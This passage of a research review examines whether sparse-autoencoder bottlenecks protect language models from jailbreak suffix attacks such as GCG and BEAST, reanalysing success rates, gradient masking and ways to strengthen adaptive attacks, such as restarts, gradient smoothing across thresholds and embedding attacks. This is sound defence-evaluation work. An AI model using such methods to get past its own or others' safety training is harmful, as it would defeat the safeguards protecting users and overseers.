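The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readings are 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset can remove the positive ones. Sparse features are rarely active together, so interference on ordinary inputs is seldom much greater than this.

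But an attacker can deliberately activate many features at once, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Suppose 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each one adds only 0.005 to the target's reading, but together they add 1, as much as the target feature itself at full strength. An offset tuned to ordinary interference is far too small to cancel this. Because the attacker works through many unrelated features, Gorton and Lewis think the mechanism could also explain why adversarial changes to images usually look like noise.

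### The best attack on five classes in a plane

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack on a simple linear classifier. An encoder matrix W turns the input x into a short code h = Wx. The score of class c is w_c · h, where w_c is the direction along which the network reads that class. An attacker who wants the network to mistake class j for class k has to raise the score of k relative to that of j. A change δ in the input alters the difference between the two scores by

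(w_k − w_j) · Wδ = δ · Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

For a change of fixed ℓ2 length, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as the vector it multiplies. The best perturbation is therefore

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The attacker should change each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction in the code and the direction from class j to class k.

Suppose the network spaces five classes evenly in a plane, like the pentagon. Each class has one input that supplies evidence for it, and the network writes and reads that evidence along the same direction. To move from class 1 to class 2, the best attack changes the five inputs in these proportions:

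| Input for class | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.691 |
| 2 | +0.691 |
| 3 | +1.118 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.118 |

Class 3's direction is 72° from class 2's and 144° from class 1's, so its entry is cos 72° − cos 144° = 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.118. The attack changes the inputs for classes 3 and 5 more than those for classes 1 and 2, although neither is the correct class or the attacker's target. Classes 3 and 5 account for 72% of the perturbation's squared length.

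For example, suppose an input has one unit of evidence for class 1 and none for the others. If the attacker changes it by a fifth of the amounts in the table, classes 1 and 2 have equal scores. Class 1 still has 0.86 units of evidence, nearly four times as much as any other class, but even a slight further change in the same direction makes the network classify the input as class 2.

With five dimensions, the network could give each class a direction perpendicular to all the others. The best attack would lower the evidence for class 1, raise the evidence for class 2 by the same amount and leave the other evidence unchanged. Each score would equal the evidence for its class, so the network would switch to class 2 only when class 2 had more evidence. The changed input wouldn't be an adversarial example, because the right answer would have changed too.

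### Tests where the right answer is known

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of task. The right answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute it after every attack, which isn't possible with photographs. The perturbations PGD found were close to those the formula predicts. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

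When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any of the perturbation sizes tried. With fewer dimensions than classes, robust accuracy fell quickly:

| Size of the code | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

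Adding classes also makes the task harder, which could lower robust accuracy by itself. But in the table, the network with 8 classes in 2 dimensions kept 11.1% accuracy, while the one with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept 87.2%, so crowding seems to matter much more than the number of classes. In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

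Gradient masking can't explain these results. The networks are linear, so the gradient of a score difference is the same everywhere and points in the direction of the weakness. Attacks that use no gradients also found it, though less precisely. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity to the predicted perturbation was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates slopes by comparing losses, and 0.55 for Square Attack.

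The number of dimensions does not fully determine how an attack works, and Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in a plane. In both of their models, classes 1 and 2 point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2 in the first model and (1, −1)/√2 in the second. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves class 3's input unchanged in the first model but changes it more than any other input in the second. With the same perturbation budget, the attacker can shift the difference between the scores of classes 1 and 2 41% further in the second model. If SAEs protected only by lowering rank, these two models would be equally safe, because they have the same number of open directions.

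The same theory predicts when attacks transfer. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing up the inputs raised the figure to 33%. When correlations were strong enough that every network had nearly the same arrangement, it was 98%. A transferred attack can therefore fail just because the second network arranges its features differently, even if that network is equally easy to attack directly.

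### Narrow bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow linear bottleneck before the final layer of a vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For each successful attack, they compared the change in every uninvolved class's score with the change predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The table shows the average correlation between the two, along with accuracy under PGD with a limit of 2/255.

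| Dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Attacked as a share of unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |

As the bottleneck tightens, the overlaps grow and predict the attacks better. The same trend appeared on three other image datasets and in two other architectures. One of these, a ResNet-50, still classified 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with a two-dimensional bottleneck, so the trend does not depend on the network becoming inaccurate. However, part of the correlation probably follows from having so few dimensions. In two dimensions, there are few directions in which an attack can move an image from one class to another, so it will almost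 inevitably disturb the other classes in roughly the predicted way.

The two-dimensional network kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy under attack than the ten-dimensional one, so the table does not show that a tighter bottleneck makes the classifier easier to attack. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, reported that this share fell as the bottleneck narrowed. Stevinson and colleagues emphasize that accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the bottleneck tightened, in step with accuracy on unaltered images, while accuracy under attack was low at every width. They conclude that the vulnerability is not simply a result of reduced capacity. That may be right, but if interference in the final layer were the main weakness, cutting the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 should have helped, and it didn't. The attack may also have been too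 strong for a fair test, since it defeated even the widest network on about 85% of the images that network could otherwise classify.

The ten-dimensional network has a dimension for every class and little overlap between classes, yet PGD still cut its accuracy from 89.1% to 13.8%. Networks without superposition among their classes can evidently be attacked too, although earlier layers may contain unmeasured superposition. Stevinson and colleagues accept this and claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and they suggest that this weakness may be superposition in networks short of capacity and something else in others.

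A network can also become narrow without an inserted bottleneck. In a vision transformer, weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training choices may therefore produce the same crowding, though this experiment measured the structure of attacks, not how often they succeeded.

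In the paper's appendix, the researchers also tested whether SAEs are suitable for studying attacks by running an image model on an SAE's reconstructions. They started with ImageNet photographs that a CLIP vision transformer classified correctly and altered each one until the model got it wrong. They then inserted an SAE at one layer at a time. At layers 2, 5 and 8, the model recovered the right answer for only 1% to 2% of the altered images, while keeping 99% accuracy on the originals. At layer 11 it recovered 11%, but accuracy on the originals fell to 86%. They hadn't optimized the attack against the SAE, so a bottleneck that disrupts finished attacks should have corrected many of these errors. The result doesn't suggest that the SAE created new weaknesses, but it contrasts with the large drops that Saiyed and colleagues found for suffixes in language models.

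### Does robustness also reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis work at Goodfire, the company that trained the SAEs for the LLaMA models in the 2026 study. They asked whether changing superposition changes robustness, and vice versa.

Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Networks use more superposition when features are rarer, so the researchers varied superposition by training 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They measured superposition as the number of features stored per dimension. The attack took one gradient step, with a little added noise, and its size was 10% of the average input's length. They compared the vulnerability of each network's reconstruction with that of a network without superposition.

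Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The dip probably occurs because each feature then interferes with only one other, and a ReLU can remove the negative value. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number, which agrees with the three-class example above.

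Networks with more superposition were also tested on sparser data, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that the sparser data should have made these networks look more robust, not less, because fewer active features leave fewer open paths through the ReLUs.

They then trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At a given level of sparsity, adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. If robustness requires less superposition, adversarial training leaves a network able to store fewer features, which might explain why it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. But the robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict,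 so superposition can't have been the only thing that changed.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because they had no method for controlling superposition. They also could not measure superposition directly, so they used the reconstruction error of an SAE as a proxy. An SAE with a fixed number of active features should reconstruct a network's activations less accurately if the network packs more features into the same space. They trained TopK SAEs with 8, 16 or 32 active features on versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, that had been trained to resist attacks of different strengths. At each sparsity level, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

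Gorton and Lewis know of no other change that would lower the error. But even if the error does track superposition, superposition might fall as a side effect. Adversarial training could teach a network to drop fragile features. The network would then store fewer features and be harder to attack, but it would be more robust because of which features it lost, not because interference fell. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* finds that an SAE reconstructs a hardened model more accurately. This fits both the idea that sparse codes suit robust models and the idea that robust models contain less superposition, so it doesn't favour either.

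### Weights that amplify a few directions

Compression can also affect a network's weights. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR in 2026, studies compressible weights, in which a few neurons or singular values dominate and the rest can be removed with little loss. Melih Barsbey and Tolga Birdal co-wrote both this paper and Stevinson's, so the two arguments are not fully independent.

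A layer's weight matrix stretches a change in its input by different amounts in different directions. The singular values are these stretching factors, and the largest is the most the layer can stretch any change. The total weight norm, or Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

Suppose a layer has 400 equal singular values and a total norm of 20. Each singular value is then 1, since √(400 × 1²) = 20. If the layer instead has only 4 nonzero singular values, all equal, and the same total norm, each is 10, since √(4 × 10²) = 20. The layer now stretches changes along four directions tenfold and erases all the others. The typical stretch (the root mean square) for a random change is still 1, because most of the change falls in directions that the layer erases. But an attacker can put the whole change into one of the four directions.

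Barsbey and colleagues express this as a bound. For a layer of width h with k dominant singular values,

largest singular value ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h / k) × total norm.

Here ε is the share of the sum of singular values that lies outside the dominant k, and β measures how unequal those k are, with 0 meaning equal. A smaller k makes the bound larger, and so does a larger β. Multiplying the bounds for all the layers, with a correction for how well the strongest directions of successive layers line up, gives a limit L on how much the whole network can amplify a change. For a classifier with two classes, they then prove that

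loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + δ × L × ‖C‖,

where δ is the largest change the attacker may make and ‖C‖ is the size of the final layer's weights.

The bound is very loose for highly compressible layers. In the example, it rises from 1 to 100 while the largest singular value rises only from 1 to 10. It also exceeds the total norm of 20, which no singular value can exceed. Barsbey and colleagues say they gave up some tightness to get terms that are easy to interpret. An upper bound also can't prove that a network is vulnerable, because the network may do much better than its bound. Their measurements are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. When they varied the rank of networks with two hidden layers, the bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack. This shows that the bound ranks such networks well, though only for one small architecture.

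### Experiments on compressible networks

Barsbey and colleagues first tested the mechanism on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons, trained on MNIST. They used a penalty that concentrates the weights in a few singular values, and rescaled the weights throughout training to keep their total norm constant. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply. As the theory predicts, the attacks also lined up more closely with the dominant directions, and the network amplified them more relative to the image.

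They then made larger networks compressible in several ways, including low-rank layers and penalties that favour a few dominant neurons. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell as the weights became more compressible. It also fell as a share of ordinary accuracy, so lower ordinary accuracy does not fully explain the drop. The same happened in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers also fine-tuned a finished CLIP model on captioned photographs with a penalty that made its weights more compressible. The model became easier to attack when tested on ImageNet without further training. Fine-tuning alone can therefore introduce the weakness into a model that many other systems reuse.

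Adversarial training made the ResNets more robust overall, but the more compressible ones were still easier to attack. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, then retrained only the final layer on CIFAR-10. Networks that had been more compressible on the first task were less robust on the second.

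Barsbey and colleagues tested the mechanism more specifically with universal adversarial examples, in which the attacker adds one fixed perturbation to many different images. Larger weights make a network more sensitive in general, but a few dominant directions should give the attacker a perturbation that works on almost any image. As expected, increasing the total weight norm made fully connected networks more vulnerable only to ordinary attacks, whereas increasing compressibility made them more vulnerable to universal ones too. Conversely, training a network against universal examples made its dominant terms more equal.

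All these results compare networks with more or less compressible weights, mostly before pruning, which deletes the least important neurons. Barsbey and colleagues pruned a compressible ResNet and an ordinary one, both adversarially trained. The compressible network did not match the ordinary network's unpruned accuracy at any level of pruning, with or without an attack. But the ordinary network lost accuracy much faster as pruning increased, so the compressible network was more robust under heavy pruning.

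### Earlier findings that sparsity helps

Several earlier studies found that sparser networks were more robust. Barsbey and colleagues cite examples from 2018, 2020 and 2022. They also cite a 2025 study by Yangqi Feng and others, which found that moderate sparsity improved robustness but extreme sparsity made networks fragile again.

They answer that the effect depends on the type and degree of compression. Compressing a network can concentrate the weights in a few directions, which harms robustness, but it can also shrink them overall, which helps. They observed both effects with a standard penalty that favours a few dominant neurons, and the harm from concentration eventually outweighed the benefit of smaller weights. This could explain why moderate sparsity helps and extreme sparsity harms. Their cleanest experiments hold the total norm constant, and so leave out one of the benefits that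 compression often has in practice.

They also suggest that compression might close off directions in the representation that ordinary data never uses. This idea is close to the bottleneck hypothesis, and they leave it to future work.

Their theorem even implies that one kind of sparsity protects. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the relevant quantity is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one neuron. The bound on it is

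(1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√(h·r) + h·e)/k × total norm,

where k, ε and β now describe how strongly a few neurons dominate the layer, r is the number of large weights in each neuron, and e is the relative size of the neuron's remaining weights. Fewer dominant neurons raise the bound, but fewer large weights within each neuron lower it. If each neuron uses only 5% of its inputs and ignores the rest, the bound is about 4.5 times smaller than if it uses them all equally. The calculation for sparse principal component analysis gave the same factor, for the same reason. A layer whose neurons each read a few inputs can therefore be more robust than a dense one, provided that no small group of neurons dominates it.

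## Whether the attacker has fewer options or only a worse search

The studies of superposition and compressible weights concern networks that learned under compression. For an SAE added to a finished model, the main dispute is whether it leaves few working suffixes or only makes them hard to find. Both views predict the main result of the 2026 study, that GCG succeeds less often against a defended model. No search will find many suffixes if few work, but if they are only hard to find, there should be traces of some that GCG missed.

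The study's appendix gives results by model, and such traces appear for only some models. Saiyed and colleagues do not make most of the comparisons that follow, so the conclusions are this report's inferences from their published figures.

### Attacks made for the defended model

In the table, the transfer attack uses suffixes that GCG found on the plain model, and the adaptive attack uses suffixes that GCG found on the defended model. The last column is the rate for the plain model divided by the rate for the adaptive attack.

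| Model | Plain model, attacked directly | Defended model, transfer attack | Defended model, adaptive attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% | 2.2-fold |
| Gemma-2 9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% | 2.0-fold |
| Gemma-2 27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 1.8-fold |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% | 3.5-fold |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 7.8-fold |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 3.3-fold |
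| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 32.4% | 38.2% | 1.5-fold |

Saiyed and colleagues left Qwen out of their medians. The SAE lowered the success rate of direct attacks on all seven models, and the lowest rate without the SAE (43.1%) is higher than the highest rate with it (41.5%). The reduction therefore doesn't come from only one or two models.

On the two smaller Gemma models, the adaptive attack succeeded three to four times as often as the transfer attack, as one would expect when the attacker can search the target itself. Transfer attacks therefore greatly understate how vulnerable these defended models are. On Gemma-2 9B, the SAE seemed to remove 68 percentage points of GCG's success, but adapting the attack recovered 29 of them. At an L0 of 11, transferred suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time, and an adaptive attacker might likewise do several times better.

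The LLaMA models show the opposite pattern. Suffixes that GCG optimized against the defended model worked on it less often than suffixes made without knowledge of the SAE. Both searches choose from the same 20-token strings, so the search through the SAE could have found any suffix that the other search found. For some requests, then, a working suffix existed, but GCG missed it when searching through the SAE. A transfer attack that beats a direct one is a standard sign of gradient masking.

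For the 8B model, the gap is a little over two standard errors, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. For the 70B model, the gap is about three and a half standard errors. The two 70B rates may come from different sets of requests, because their standard errors imply about 145 requests for the transfer attack and over 200 for the adaptive one. Even if the transfer attack had failed on every missing request, it would have succeeded about 12% of the time, which is still twice the adaptive rate.

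An attacker can run both attacks and keep whichever works better. The reduction is then 2.2-fold for the 8B LLaMA model and 2.4-fold for the 70B one. Across the six main models, the largest reduction falls from 7.8-fold to 3.3-fold, while the smallest stays at 1.8-fold. The 7.8-fold reduction is thus probably due more to GCG's failure than to the SAE's protection. Even the lower figures may overstate that protection, since the adaptive suffixes did worse on both defended LLaMA models than no suffix.

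Another result from the 70B model supports the hypothesis. The suffixes that GCG found through the SAE worked on the plain model 42.7% of the time, almost as often as suffixes made for that model and about twice as often as the request with no suffix. If the gradients through the SAE had been useless, GCG should have returned something close to random strings. Instead, it found effective attacks on the plain model, which the defended model resisted.

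This doesn't explain why the search ended with suffixes that work nearly eight times as often on a model it was not attacking. GCG may have got stuck, or its objective may suit the defended model badly. GCG optimizes for an agreeing opening, and the defended model may agree and then fail to produce anything harmful. Comparing the attack loss of both kinds of suffix on the defended model would help to tell these explanations apart, without a new search. If the transferred suffixes have the lower loss, GCG missed suffixes that better met its own objective. If they have the higher loss and still succeed more often, the objective is a poor measure of success. An attacker could try to correct either problem.

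### Features missing from the LLaMA autoencoders

Missing SAE features further complicate the LLaMA results. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 30% of the features from its 8B SAE and 3.5% from its 70B SAE. These figures include both "dead" features, which never activate, and harmful ones, most of which concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. Goodfire also states on the 8B SAE's download page that it removed toxic features before release.

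Whatever those features represented now becomes part of the reconstruction error, which the defended model discards. The defended LLaMA models may therefore be worse at writing harmful answers for a reason unrelated to sparsity. In one sense this leaves the attacker with fewer options, but it is closer to deleting forbidden topics than to narrowing a channel. Saiyed and colleagues don't mention the removal.

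The removal of features could help explain why suffixes found through the 70B SAE work so much better without the SAE. It is probably a partial explanation at best, because the 70B SAE lost a far smaller share of its features than the 8B one and still showed the larger reduction under adaptive attack. Goodfire offers safety researchers access to the removed features on request, so someone could repeat the attacks with the complete SAEs.

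### Jumps in the encoders

The SAEs in the study also differ in whether their output can jump. Lieberum and colleagues kept each feature's decoder direction in the Gemma SAEs at length 1 during training. As a result, when a feature passes its JumpReLU threshold θ, the reconstruction jumps by a distance of θ, which the gradient does not reflect.

Saiyed and colleagues' code documentation lists an ordinary ReLU for the LLaMA SAEs, so they have no such jumps. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same design for an earlier SAE. Goodfire avoided TopK and JumpReLU because they seemed to produce some features that were active very often. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* presents the newer SAEs as a continuation of that work.

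The Mistral SAE probably has an ordinary ReLU too. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that it was trained with a penalty on feature strengths, which a TopK encoder would not need.

The TopK SAEs in the LLaMA-3.1 8B ablations and the one on Qwen use a variant that keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token. *BatchTopK*, which introduced the variant, notes that a single threshold for all features can replace this rule after training. The SAE then behaves like a JumpReLU, so a feature's activation jumps from zero at the threshold, and the number of active features can differ between tokens.

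Jumps are probably not the main reason for GCG's failures. If they were, the signs of masking should appear on Gemma and Qwen, but they appear on the two LLaMA models, whose SAEs are continuous. GCG is also less affected by jumps than a pure gradient attack, because it measures the true loss of every swap it tries, which includes the effect of any feature that switches on.

A ReLU can still mislead the search, because inactive features contribute no gradient. Goodfire reports an L0 of 91 for the 8B SAE, meaning that an average of 91 of its roughly 65,000 features, or about 0.14%, are active at each token. The missing gradients alone could cause a search to miss a good suffix. However, this applies to every SAE in the study, so it does not explain why only the LLaMA models show the sign.

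The absence of that sign on Gemma doesn't prove that its gradients are good, because a transfer attack and an adaptive attack can miss the same suffixes.

### BEAST as a gradient-free control

BEAST uses no gradients, so its lower success on defended models is good evidence against masking only if BEAST works as an attack in the first place. On the plain models, BEAST suffixes succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, while the same requests with no suffix succeeded 30.9% of the time. The suffix lowered the success rate from 52.8% to 31.2% on Gemma-2 27B and from 48.6% to 26.0% on Mistral. BEAST beat the bare request on only one plain model, the 70B LLaMA, by 0.9 percentage points.

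A method that makes plain models less likely to give harmful answers can't show whether an SAE resists attack. BEAST's average success rate fell to 9.8% on the defended models, about half its rate on the plain models. The rate for bare requests also fell by about half, so the drop may have nothing to do with how well BEAST searched.

Making BEAST's suffixes on the model being attacked hardly helped either. On the defended models, suffixes made on those models averaged 9.8%, and suffixes made on the plain models averaged 9.4%. On the plain Gemma-2 2B, suffixes made on the defended model did better than those made on the plain model, at 20.7% against 13.8%.

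The statistical support is also weak. Saiyed and colleagues report p = 0.0411 for BEAST, from a test that treats the plain and defended models as two unrelated groups of six. A paired test is more natural because each defended model has a plain counterpart. BEAST's success rate fell on five models and rose on LLaMA-3.1 8B, from 12.4% to 17.0%. A signed-rank test on the six pairs gives p = 0.06.

BEAST did better than adaptive GCG on both defended LLaMA models, with 17.0% against 14.2% on the 8B model and 10.6% against 5.5% on the 70B one. This adds little to the evidence of masking from transfer attacks. It can be a sign of masking when a small search without gradients beats a large one with them, but BEAST didn't clearly beat the bare request on either model, so it may just have spoiled fewer of the requests that would have succeeded anyway.

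### What the gradients did during the search

Saiyed and colleagues support the bottleneck explanation with measurements taken during GCG runs. At each step, they put the gradients for the 20 suffix tokens into a matrix with one row per token and calculated its singular values. The matrix's effective rank estimates how many directions the gradients use. Its condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest.

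| Measurement | LLaMA-3.1 8B, plain | LLaMA-3.1 8B, defended | Gemma-2 9B, plain | Gemma-2 9B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of successive gradients | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Attack loss | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Effective rank | 1.88 | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Largest singular value over the second | 24 | 28 | 8 | 8 |
| Condition number | 543 | 745 | 431 | 402 |

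They conclude that the SAE shrinks the attacker's search space and that the pattern is similar in both models. The first two rows support this for both models, but the other three, which measure how concentrated the gradients are, support it only for LLaMA. On Gemma, the changes in effective rank (p = 0.644) and the ratio of singular values (p = 0.093) are not significant, and the condition number changed in the opposite direction.

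Even on LLaMA, the effective rank fell by only 8.7%, and it was already very low. The gradient matrix had 20 rows, so its rank could have been as high as 20, but a single direction accounted for 98.3% of the variance on the plain model and 98.6% with the SAE. The rank argument for SAEs concerns a limit of about 91 directions per token at the layer where the SAE sits. A matrix that uses fewer than two directions can't show whether that limit matters, so these measurements are only weak evidence for or against the argument.

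The rise in similarity is large and appears in both models, but its meaning is unclear. Saiyed and colleagues interpret it as stagnation, but on a smooth landscape similar gradients would help the attacker, because a direction that was good at one step would still be good at the next. The rise would fit a landscape made of large flat pieces, on which the same features stay active and the gradient changes little until the search crosses an edge. It would also fit a search that got stuck for some other reason and kept returning to nearly the same suffix. It doesn't suggest a jagged landscape like that of k-Winners-Take-All, where gradients stop being useful after a tiny step.

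Both views predict a higher attack loss, but the loss would also rise if the SAE made the model worse at predicting any text, including an agreeing opening. The attack loss rose by 0.26 on LLaMA and 0.23 on Gemma. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* found an even larger rise on ordinary text for a very sparse SAE in Gemma-2 2B. If the attack loss is averaged per token, as it usually is, general damage could account for much of the increase. Measuring the loss on ordinary text with the same two SAEs would show how much.

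A GCG run could test the reliability of the gradients more directly. For every swap GCG tries, the gradient gives a predicted change in loss, and running the model gives the actual change. If the two correlate much less on the defended model than on the plain one, the SAE has made the gradient less reliable. If the correlation is the same and good swaps are rarer, that would support the hypothesis.

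### Features that the attacks share

The other part of the explanation is that attacks depend on a common set of SAE features. To test this, Saiyed and colleagues listed the most active features for each suffix and measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Pairs of attack suffixes scored 0.36 on average, while an attack suffix and a random text scored 0.09. They conclude from this four-fold difference that attacks converge on a shared set of features.

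The paper's appendix has a fairer comparison, in which pairs of random texts scored 0.33. If each text had a list of 100 features, two attack suffixes would share about 53, two random texts about 50, and an attack suffix and a random text about 17. Attack suffixes therefore resemble each other more than they resemble random text, but random texts resemble each other almost as much. Random text is an imperfect baseline, though, because some pairs would overlap for trivial reasons, such as both being strings of digits.

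The results also differ by model. On LLaMA-3.1 8B, GCG and BEAST suffixes overlapped more than random texts did (0.37 and 0.46, against 0.28). On Gemma-2 9B and Mistral, the suffixes overlapped no more than random texts, and sometimes less.

BEAST suffixes had about the same average overlap as GCG suffixes, 0.37 against 0.35, although BEAST barely worked as an attack, so high overlap can't be what makes a suffix succeed. Comparing successful and failed GCG suffixes for the same requests, and looking for features that only the successful ones activate, would be more informative. Suresh and colleagues found such a difference for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, so the idea of adversarial features may still be right.

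### Longer searches

If the SAE only slows the search, giving GCG more time should help. Saiyed and colleagues ran GCG for 1,500 steps instead of 500, on 50 requests each for Gemma-2 9B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. The success rate of plain-model suffixes against the SAE fell from 10% to 4% on Gemma (from five requests to two) and stayed at 34% on LLaMA.

But the extra steps went into attacking a model with no bottleneck. They do not report the number needed, which is how often suffixes optimized for 1,500 steps on the defended model succeed against that model.

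With those suffixes, success on the plain Gemma model rose from 32% to 38%, a difference of three requests. On the plain LLaMA model, it rose from 24% to 64%, far too much to be chance. The search through the LLaMA SAE had evidently not finished after 500 steps, because it went on to find much stronger suffixes. It is unknown whether these also worked better on the defended model. But LLaMA-3.1 8B is one of the two models on which the adaptive attack did worse than the transfer attack, and perhaps the simplest explanation is that the adaptive attack ran for too few steps.

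### Experiments that could decide

Restarts would be the easiest addition, but Saiyed and colleagues report none. GCG makes random choices, so a second run on the same request can end with a different suffix. On the defended LLaMA-3.1 8B, 14.2% of runs succeeded. If every run had an independent 14.2% chance of success, at least one of ten runs would succeed for 78% of requests. If the same requests always succeeded and the others always failed, the figure would stay at 14.2%. The real result would presumably lie between the two, and a fair comparison would give the plain model the same number of runs. One of the runs on the defended model should start from the suffix found on the plain model, so that the adaptive attack can build on the transferred one.

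A proper gradient-free control could use GCG itself. The attacker would pick swaps at random, rather than from a shortlist based on the gradient, and run the same number of trials. The gap between the two versions would measure how much the gradient helps. If the gap is wide on the plain model and vanishes on the defended one, the SAE protects at least partly by making gradients useless.

An attacker can also smooth the gradient by averaging it over noisy copies of the input. Eustratiadis and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All network to 33.1% with ten smoothed steps, whereas 100 ordinary steps left it much higher. With 16 noisy copies per step, the smoothed attack takes 160 gradients instead of 100, which is only modestly more computation.

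For the Gemma SAEs, the method of smoothing matters. Take a feature with a threshold of 1 and a current value of 0.9, and add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ordinary gradient of the feature's output is 0. About 16% of the noisy copies exceed the threshold and have a gradient of 1, so averaging the gradients gives 0.16. But the slope of the averaged output is

0.16 + (1 / 0.1) × 0.242 ≈ 2.6,

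where 0.242 is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation from its centre. The second term comes from copies that cross the threshold as the value rises, which no copy's own gradient registers. An attacker who averages gradients would therefore miss most of the effect. Comparing loss values, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-Winners-Take-All, would capture it. With an ordinary ReLU the second term is zero, so averaging gradients is enough for the LLaMA SAEs.

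Lieberum and colleagues solved a related problem when they trained the Gemma SAEs, because the ordinary gradient does not show how to adjust a threshold. They replaced it with an estimate based on values in a narrow window around the threshold. Widening the window makes the estimate less noisy but more biased. An attacker could use a similar substitute when computing gradients through the SAE.

Attacks on continuous embeddings would remove the difficulty of searching over tokens. A language model converts each token into a vector before processing it, so the attacker could adjust the suffix's vectors directly, much as an image attacker adjusts pixels. Researchers could then measure how large a change each version of the model withstands. If it takes a much larger change to make the defended model fail, the bottleneck has probably removed some of the attacker's options. If both versions fail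 at about the same size of change, the SAE mainly obstructs the search for tokens. A successful embedding attack would not prove that a matching text exists, because most vectors correspond to no token. A failed attack would not prove safety either, unless the attacker had also dealt with jumps and inactive features.

None of these attacks would show that sparsity causes whatever protection remains. That requires a different bottleneck as a control, most obviously a random projection of equal rank. Projecting Gemma-2 9B's activations onto 68 random dimensions would leave as many directions open as an SAE with 68 active features. But it would keep only about 1.9% of an activation's squared length on average, so the attack success rate would fall close to zero simply because the model no longer worked. A second control should therefore match the SAE's damage to the model instead of its rank,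 for example a random projection with enough dimensions to cause the same loss on ordinary text. If this control resists adaptive attacks as well as the SAE does, general disturbance is enough to explain the protection.

Another useful comparison would be between a trained SAE and one with random feature directions. The rank argument works for any set of directions, whereas the explanation based on shared adversarial features needs directions that correspond to features the model uses. With the same number of active features and a similar loss on ordinary text, the random SAE should protect as well as the trained one if rank matters, and less well if the learned features do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs with random baselines for interpretability. In its synthetic test, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71%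 of the variance, so good reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features.

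## Whether the defended model is more robust or just behaves differently

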